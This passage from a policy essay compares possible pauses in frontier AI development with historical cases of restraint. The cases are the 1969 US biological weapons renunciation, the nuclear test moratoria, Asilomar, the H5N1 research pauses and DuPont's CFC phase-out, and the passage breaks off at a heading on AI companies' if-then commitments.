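In a statement to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has since argued that the democracies' lead depends on computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering that lead. It says Chinese developers stay close through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, in which thousands of fake accounts collect the outputs of American models. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its advice should be discounted somewhat, but the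 effect it describes is in the same direction as in Gan's model.

The US rule of 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. If it slowed the research of all Chinese developers by half, catching up would take about sixteen months instead of twelve under the simple formula. The real effect is likely to be smaller, since Chinese developers also have Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

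Security may matter more than either formula implies. Gan treats learning as steady, but a thief who copied the leader's weights would close the gap at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state. It also thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

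Holding China back may, however, make an agreement less likely. In Gan's model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less by cooperating, but would still gain full control from a successful secret advance. Raising the leader's expected share from 50% to 60% cuts how long an agreement can last from about 19 months to about three. The calculation leaves out that a wider lead also gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which would help an agreement last. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* also lists a rival strategy of lifting the controls to keep China dependent on American chips.

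Supporters of a longer lead expect it to help diplomacy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report by the think tank IFP, argues that it would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The report also recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare for verification. But export controls give leverage mainly if the country imposing them might relax them in return for something. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out the most obvious concession the United States could offer.

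## Governments that held back weapons on their own

A country or company that leads with time to spare can hold back without a promise from its rival. American and Soviet leaders held back weapons without such a promise several times between 1958 and 1992. Declassified documents explain the American decisions fairly well. The Soviet decisions are less well understood, and Moscow still keeps its papers on the most important of them secret.

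### Biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the programme that spring, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, condensed the review into ten pages for a meeting on 30 October. They described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political damage from keeping a full arsenal was unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured limiting the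 programme to defence.

The staff knew very little about what the Soviet Union was doing, and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". This uncertainty, normally a reason not to disarm, hardly mattered because they thought retaliating with germs would be too slow to achieve anything, whatever the other side had.

In the two-country game described earlier, these governments correspond to a country playing for a very small prize. With Gan's prize of 4, a country pauses alone when the risk is above 0.70. That threshold falls to 0.40 with a prize of 2 and to zero with a prize of 1.2. A government that expects to gain almost nothing from a weapon can therefore give it up even if it doesn't think the danger is great.

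The same review covered chemical weapons, which the United States decided to keep. It had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials generally agreed that Soviet forces in Europe were better equipped. One plausible reason to keep an arsenal was that retaliating in kind would force the attackers to fight in masks and protective clothing too. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, issued the decisions in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which said that the United States would renounce all biological warfare and keep only defensive research, but would retain chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation.

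The United States destroyed a working biological arsenal for which civilian officials could see no use. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Nixon (1969) also supported the principles of a British draft treaty and promised to clarify its provisions "to assure that necessary safeguards are included". American and Soviet negotiators then removed the provisions for on-site inspection (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, with standby factories that could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a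 year.

The older Soviet programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later said that the military had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes its revival largely to genetic engineering. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to modernise Soviet biology and apparently told the leadership that the new methods could produce much better weapons, which the Americans were likely to develop. This account relies mainly on interviews with former weapons scientists, none of whom had the clearance to know about decisions at the top. A colleague of Ovchinnikov's remembered being alerted to the field by a *Nature* paper on isolating bacterial genes, published on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement. The American review may well have been right about the weapons of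 1969, but it did not cover how advances in biology over the next few years would change their value.

American agencies also undermined the president's message. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the operation might have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Neither government had a way to confirm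 that the other was keeping its commitment.

The programme stayed secret until October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. The American renunciation held throughout because it had never depended on Soviet compliance.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

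Nuclear tests were worth much more to the governments that stopped them. Weapon designers needed test explosions to develop new warheads, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive fallout made the tests unpopular around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That May, President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He wanted a halt but did not want to fight the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs.

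According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great pressure. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring stations could detect nearly all atmospheric tests of one kiloton or more and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. A day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

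Eisenhower's advisers also expected the halt to favour the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that the country should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958, and that under a monitored ban the Soviet Union could improve little except its smallest weapons without a great risk of detection. Top officials under both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, believed the American lead made a ban advantageous, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reports Secretary of State John Foster Dulles telling reporters that some Western experts thought Soviet scientists had reached the same conclusion at the summer's talks, and that Moscow had lost interest as a result. A mutual freeze preserves a lead that pausing alone would use up, so the leader has a reason to propose one and the follower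 has a reason to refuse.

All three countries hurried to test in September and October, before the halt began, and the Soviet Union continued after 31 October, the agreed date. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". If he had applied his own condition strictly, the halt would have ended in its first week. The Soviet Union had already fired its last shot on 3 November, and the halt then held for almost 34 months.

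Time reported in 1959 that the halt seriously hindered American work on compact warheads with less fallout. Eisenhower extended it that year over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1960 the United States declared itself free to resume after giving notice, so the halt continued without any formal promise.

Meanwhile, the negotiators could not agree on inspections. In January 1959 the Americans announced that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet delegates disputed the figures, and they were right. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the error took years to find. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

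By the summer of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, and officials in Washington suspected secret Soviet tests, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The American public, whose fear of fallout had helped to bring about the halt, favoured testing by two to one in a July poll. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric ones in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, making up for some of the tests they had missed during the halt.

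Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, announcing in *American University Commencement* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (Kennedy, 1963). He and his speechwriter hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*. Negotiators agreed on a treaty on 25 July, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

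The speech probably got more credit than it deserved. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides, and Washington had been proposing a limited ban on and off since 1959. The treaty was also much easier to accept than a complete ban. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, which removed the dispute over inspectors, and both could keep testing underground. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring. Burr and Montford think the treaty succeeded as a public health measure but helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. An AI company that stopped its large training runs but continued its small experiments could similarly shift its work to those experiments.

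Neither China nor France signed. China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France carried out 50.

### A halt the rival ignored, and one that Congress imposed

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that American weapons needed testing, and that nobody could verify a ban well enough. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a few weeks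 after the first American test of that year.

Gorbachev held back from nuclear testing for nearly nineteen months, although the United States did not do the same. The Soviet Union could accept this because its tens of thousands of existing warheads worked just as well without new tests. He had some influence on American politics, since the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests. But the House dropped the demand before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik that October.

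The American halt came six years later, in 1992, when Congress forced it on a reluctant George H. W. Bush by attaching a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill he wanted for other reasons. After that, the law allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety and reliability, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. By 1992 the Cold War was over, Russia had already stopped testing, and France had suspended its tests that spring. Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, and the United States carried out none of the 15 tests. China continued testing until 1996, and France briefly resumed. The main nuclear powers signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The United States never ratified it, but the American moratorium was still in force when Burr (2010) published documents on the subject in *The Test Ban Challenge*.

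### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed but left the Soviet Union close to collapse, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. President Bush wanted them back under secure central control. The latest treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate, and he could not wait that long.

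On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American withdrawal depend on it. Gorbachev responded with similar measures on 5 October. His measures also covered nuclear mines and some air-defence warheads, and included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, and Yeltsin reaffirmed and extended them in January 1992.

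The United States gave up little. About 2,000 warheads for artillery and short-range missiles had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved that July. If fired from western Germany, many would have landed in the east of the newly united country or in countries that were no longer enemies. The United States also kept its air-dropped nuclear bombs in Europe.

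The initiatives had no inspections, no exchange of data and no legal force. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, so nobody could calculate what share had been destroyed. By 2004 American officials were complaining that Russia had not fully kept its promises. But Soviet forces had moved the short-range weapons out of Ukraine by May 1992, and Russia later destroyed a large part of its stock. If Bush had insisted on verification first, he would probably have had to negotiate it with the Soviet Union, which dissolved at the end of 1991.

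### What the halts had in common

| Halt | What the state gave up | Response | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | New warhead designs | Three powers stopped | Good in the air, weak underground | Collapse in 1961 |
| US atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little, as underground tests continued | Treaty in eight weeks | Good, from outside | Lasting treaty; China and France stayed out |
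| US biological weapons, 1969 | Working weapons with no clear use | Secret Soviet expansion, then Soviet signature of the treaty | None | US renunciation lasted |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Nearly 19 months of tests | US continued | Seismic instruments | Soviet tests resumed in 1987 |
| US short-range weapons, 1991 | Weapons with little remaining purpose | Similar pledge in eight days | Almost none | Large cuts, Russian compliance in doubt |
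| US nuclear tests, 1992 | New warhead designs | Russia had stopped; China continued | Seismic instruments | Moratorium still in force in 2010 |

The most consistent condition was that the government expected to lose little by holding back, and timing often reduced the loss further. The Soviet Union announced its 1958 halt after finishing a series of tests, and the Reagan administration complained that it did the same in 1985. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested as much as they could before their moratorium began. An AI company that announces a pause just after completing a large training run similarly gives up less than it appears to.

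Governments set time limits when they gave up something they still wanted. Eisenhower offered one year, Gorbachev began with five months, and Congress began with nine months. Nixon and Bush set no limit when they gave up weapons they considered nearly useless. A short limit makes it easier to agree to halt something a government still wants, because opponents can expect another chance to end the halt. Several of these halts outlasted their first deadline by years.

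A rival's response mattered more for keeping a halt going than for starting one. Nixon renounced biological weapons without needing a Soviet response, and Bush ordered cuts to tactical nuclear weapons before he had one. Halts that required a greater sacrifice depended more on what the rival did. Eisenhower kept his halt on nuclear testing through a few days of Soviet tests but warned that he would reconsider if they continued, and Gorbachev ended his own after a year and a half because the United States had not joined it.

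Domestic pressure worked both for and against restraint, as the 1961 poll shows. The outcome depended less often on public opinion than on whether a political authority was willing to overrule the people who built or used the weapons. Eisenhower overruled the Atomic Energy Commission, Nixon decided against the Joint Chiefs, and Congress overruled Bush. An AI company has no such authority above it unless its government acts as one.

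### Did they give up anything they wanted?

Sceptics can reply that states give up only weapons they did not much want. Nixon's review is good evidence for this, since the same officials assessed two kinds of weapon in the same months and he gave up only the one they considered useless. The hydrogen bomb is another example. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing it, and some of them hoped that the Soviet Union would hold back too. President Harry Truman went ahead in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, because the weapon seemed too valuable to give up and he did not trust the Soviet Union.

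The test halts fit less well with the view that governments give up only weapons they want little. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories badly wanted to test between 1958 and 1961, but Eisenhower stopped them. The Soviet Union also gave up something of value when it halted its tests in 1985. The view explains nothing if the only evidence that a leader didn't really want the tests is that he stopped them. Governments can also value the same technology differently, as Washington and Moscow did when they reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons within about two years of each other.

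Governments have stopped valuable military work for one to three years while they tested a rival's intentions, so the sceptics are mostly wrong about temporary halts. They are mostly right about permanent renunciation, though, because none of these cases shows a government permanently giving up a capability it considered decisive. Many officials in Washington and Beijing now see advanced AI as such a capability.

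### Where AI differs

The state was the only customer for biological weapons such as anthrax bombs, so it could end a programme by order and compensate the few laboratories that lost work. AI companies sell their models to businesses and consumers, and their investors expect much larger sales. Halting AI development would cause losses for people who never thought of themselves as taking part in an arms race.

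Civilian use also makes it harder to define what should stop. Nixon could close the offensive biological weapons programme and keep vaccine research, but even his order allowed offensive research that was necessary for defence. The Soviet Union used the overlap between civilian and weapons work to conceal much of its programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian and had a real biotechnology industry as cover. The overlap is nearly complete for AI, because the same chips and often the same model can serve customers, speed up safety research or help to build a more dangerous successor.

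The largest difference between these cases and AI may be how fast the technology advances. An American warhead from 1958 was still effective in 1961, so a halt of almost three years left the country's deterrent intact. A frontier AI model that went three years without improvement would be far out of date if others continued. The West waited almost 18 years for a defector's account of the Soviet biological programme, and it could survive the delay because it had other means of deterrence. If a follower can catch up with a paused AI leader in six to twelve months, a violation that stays hidden for even one year could decide which side ends up ahead.

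Restraint could be easier with AI than with biological weapons, because a developer of dangerous AI may be among its first victims. Giving up biological weapons did little to protect Americans from Soviet ones. Nuclear testing came closest to posing the same risk to the developer, since fallout harmed the countries that tested as well as everyone else. Burr and Montford note that a 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission spent the 1950s denying that its tests caused such harm.

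## Scientists and companies that held back a technology

In most of the weapons cases, a president or a legislature overruled the people who built or used the weapons. Scientists and companies have sometimes held back their own work before or without a government order. Molecular biologists stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974, and virologists stopped some of theirs in 2012. In the 1970s the chemical company DuPont promised to give up a leading product if evidence showed it was harmful.

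### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on molecules that included tumour genes from a virus called SV40. A colleague worried that the molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he stopped the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other scientists went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider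 the dangers, and its president asked Berg for help.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before doing the same with other animal DNA. Cohen and Boyer also signed, so the group that promised to hold off included some of the people best able to do these experiments.

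The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", which is a very low threshold for stopping. They said the halt would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and that an international meeting early in 1975 would review the matter. Many scientists protested. The National Library of Medicine's history says that everyone still observed the halt, but nobody can be certain because there were no inspectors.

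About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less about whether the added DNA would help or hinder them. Nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying pieces of animal DNA could infect higher organisms. The participants nevertheless agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead.

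The scientists could agree because they had found a precaution they could take without knowing how dangerous the experiments were. They realised at the meeting that they could engineer bacteria with little ability to multiply outside a laboratory, which they thought could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They also matched four levels of physical containment to the estimated risk, from lab coats and a ban on eating up to air locks and compulsory showers. The rules were to be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. Some experiments were still not allowed, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes.

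Under the 1974 letter, the halt could end once scientists either understood the hazards or could contain them, and they managed containment first. If the signatories had insisted on understanding the hazards, the halt could have lasted for years. The same choice would matter in an AI pause, since researchers may find a reliable way to contain a model well before they can explain how it works.

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, did not wait for an environmental review because he thought letting the research proceed was most urgent, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy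 over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. At first, the guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But the NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold its money, so it had strong influence over the field without any new law.

Twenty years later, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Those who had seen no danger in 1974 appear to have been right. The halt delayed some experiments for both sides, by about seven months if one counts to Asilomar and nearly two years if one counts to the guidelines. It is good evidence that scientists will stop for an uncertain danger when they expect to resume soon, but little evidence about whether they would accept a long halt.

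### Two pauses on dangerous viruses

The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported mutating the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. A US biosecurity advisory board wanted the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the results, and a public controversy followed.

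On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Fouchier acknowledged that the researchers were worried a government might move to stop such research, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, said the researchers did not want an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

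The pause in avian flu transmission research lasted a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. They told other scientists not to restart where governments had not yet set conditions for the work, which ruled out the United States and American-funded research abroad. Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his research that had no American funding, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government to set its conditions. Ending a pause country by country gives a head start to researchers whose governments decide quickly.

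The researchers, who most wanted to resume the work, set the conditions for resuming and decided themselves that they had met them. The conditions were to explain the work's benefits, describe their safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. None of these required anyone to show that the benefits exceeded the risks. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had made an independent assessment. *Nature* also regretted the lack of one, although it thought the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

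A series of accidents led to the next pause. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of these accidents involved viruses engineered to spread better. But the accidents made it harder to trust that even the best laboratories would prevent an escape. On 17 October the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It encouraged researchers with private or existing government funding to pause too.

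Officials said the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. They expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three. An outside contractor delivered a study of risks and benefits in April 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department finished its own rules that December. The NIH then lifted the pause. Because officials had tied the end of the pause to the new policy, every delay in producing the policy made the pause longer. Agency heads could exempt urgent work from the pause, and the NIH director said the institutes had continued to fund some experiments of this general kind, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

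Under the new rules, the health department had to review any proposal that officials could "reasonably anticipate" would create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a virus's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule about whether to do an experiment has to rely on a forecast, since it is too late to decide afterwards. A developer deciding whether to train a more capable AI model also has to forecast the model's properties.

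Forecasts also leave room for judgement about what falls under the rule. The department reviewed only four proposals in seven years, yet 63 of 361 American biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review.

In a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan, the NIH used a more exact trigger. If any of the hybrid viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain, the researchers had to stop and report it. This was an if-then commitment, as the term is used for AI, because both sides knew the threshold and the consequence before the experiment began. The rule could stop the researchers from going further with a dangerous virus, but only after they had made the first one.

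### DuPont's promise

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for cooling refrigerators and propelling aerosol sprays. DuPont sold them as Freon and had about a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. According to Multinational Monitor (1990), a DuPont vice-president told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative".

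DuPont also promised Congress that it would stop producing CFCs if credible data showed that they could not be used without a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975, this time referring to "reputable evidence". This is the closest precedent for an AI company that says in advance what would make it stop. Smith (1998), in a study of the company's ethics, observes that the promise earned DuPont some credibility and slowed the move towards a ban. DuPont did not say how much ozone loss would count, how certain the science had to be or who would judge it.

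The evidence then changed several times:

| Date | Evidence | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A theory, with no observed ozone loss | Promised to stop if data showed a threat to health |
| By 1980 | A National Academy of Sciences forecast of 16% ozone loss | Helped to organise industry against wider regulation |
| 1982–83 | New academy forecasts of 2–4% | Spent nothing on developing substitutes |
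| 1985 | A hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, cause disputed | Called in 1986 for a limit on world emissions |
| Late 1987 | Aircraft measurements linking chlorine to the hole | Still rejected dramatic cuts on 4 March 1988 |
| March 1988 | Measured ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | Announced a phase-out on 24 March |

DuPont's doubts had some basis in the early 1980s, when the academy's forecasts fell sharply, but they were much harder to defend by early 1988. That February, three senators asked the company to honour its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later, a scientific panel whose only member from industry was a DuPont scientist reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the world. DuPont reversed its position within three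 weeks of Heckert's letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, it even argued that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to halve CFC production, was too weak.

On a strict reading, DuPont kept its word, because no one had measured ozone loss over populated regions before March 1988. But a condition that requires proof of harm cannot be met until the harm has begun, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Smith argues that DuPont should have published an objective standard of proof and prepared to stop while the science was still uncertain. DuPont also took years to carry out the phase-out. In 1991 it moved its planned end date forward to 1996, about two decades after the original promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It said governments and customers still needed CFCs for existing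 equipment.

### What changed DuPont's mind

DuPont officials said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) place the real turning point in 1986 and think money mattered a great deal.

CFCs had become a poor business for American producers. Consumers in the United States turned against aerosols in 1975, and the government banned most use of CFCs in them in 1978. European producers kept selling to European aerosol makers, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The lost sales left them with too many factories, which kept prices down. By Smith's figures, DuPont's CFC division earned about 3% of its sales after tax in the early 1980s. At that margin, the $600 million of sales that DuPont later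 reported would have earned about $18 million a year. CFCs made up roughly 2% of the company's total sales.

DuPont stood to gain more from substitutes than from CFCs. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete. As long as CFCs remained legal, few customers would pay for a replacement that might cost five to ten times as much. An international limit would create a market for replacements, and DuPont expected its research to give it an advantage in that market. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

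For a decade, DuPont had treated scientific uncertainty about CFCs as a reason to wait. In September 1986 it argued instead that it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide, because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth and finding out might take decades. It thought substitutes could be on the market in about five years, given the right incentives. Research on the cause of the ozone hole was still inconclusive, but DuPont's own scientists had calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company also feared that only the United States would impose strict regulation, which would have hurt DuPont more than its foreign rivals.

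The timing supports both explanations. DuPont's 1986 change came before the strongest evidence did, and that order favours Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation. Money is a less likely reason for the reversal of March 1988, since the market for CFCs had hardly changed in the twenty days after Heckert's refusal. It seems most likely that substitutes and the treaty made DuPont willing to stop, and that the new measurements determined when it announced the decision.

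The 1987 treaty mattered because it applied to DuPont's competitors too. DuPont supported it on the understanding that its terms would give European producers no advantage. Those producers at first suspected that DuPont had called for limits because it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. Rivals of an AI company that proposed a slowdown could reasonably suspect the same of that company.

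### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and released a model of similar size.

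The staged release gave outsiders some time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI kept working on larger models, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. GPT-2 looks harmless by today's standards, and OpenAI gave up little by withholding it because the company was not selling it.

### Small fields, short halts and commercial pressure

Only a small group had to agree to each of these halts. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 letter, 39 announced the virus pause, and fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production. Frontier AI also has few leading developers. But the biologists depended heavily on one public funder, which could enforce rules by withholding grants, whereas AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

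The biologists also stopped only certain experiments and could do other work in the meantime. They expected to resume within months, and their competitors had stopped too, so nobody was supposed to fall behind in publishing. By contrast, a pause in training the most capable AI models would interrupt a frontier developer's main work.

One objection to using these cases as precedents for AI is that commercial pressure was far weaker, and for the biologists this is largely correct. The organisers of Asilomar noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit it, in 1976, when the halt was almost over. If the danger had come to light five years later, a halt would also have required companies with investors to stop, and the NIH could not have pressed them to do so by cutting off grants.

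DuPont did face commercial pressure, and its behaviour mostly supports the objection. It resisted limits on CFCs while they had no affordable substitute and its rivals could keep selling them. It accepted limits once CFCs were earning it little, it had a replacement to sell and a treaty was going to bind its competitors. CFCs also made up only about 2% of its sales. For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, frontier models are almost the whole business, and they have no safer product to sell instead at a higher price.

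But the DuPont case also suggests that a company with money at stake will sometimes support restraint. Maxwell and Briscoe describe an alliance of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists and the largest producers wanted the same rules for different reasons. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not afford to develop substitutes. Large AI developers could similarly gain from safety requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Such requirements would reduce competition, but they would slow the leading developers only if they also limited what those developers could train.

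## What AI companies have said would make them stop

Several frontier developers have made promises about AI that resemble DuPont's promise about CFCs. These promises appear mostly in published safety frameworks, which list the model abilities that would alarm the company and how it would respond. They are the closest thing to a written threshold for slowing down. They can be compared by what triggers a stop, whether rivals' behaviour matters, who decides, which work stops and what allows it to resume.

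### If-then commitments

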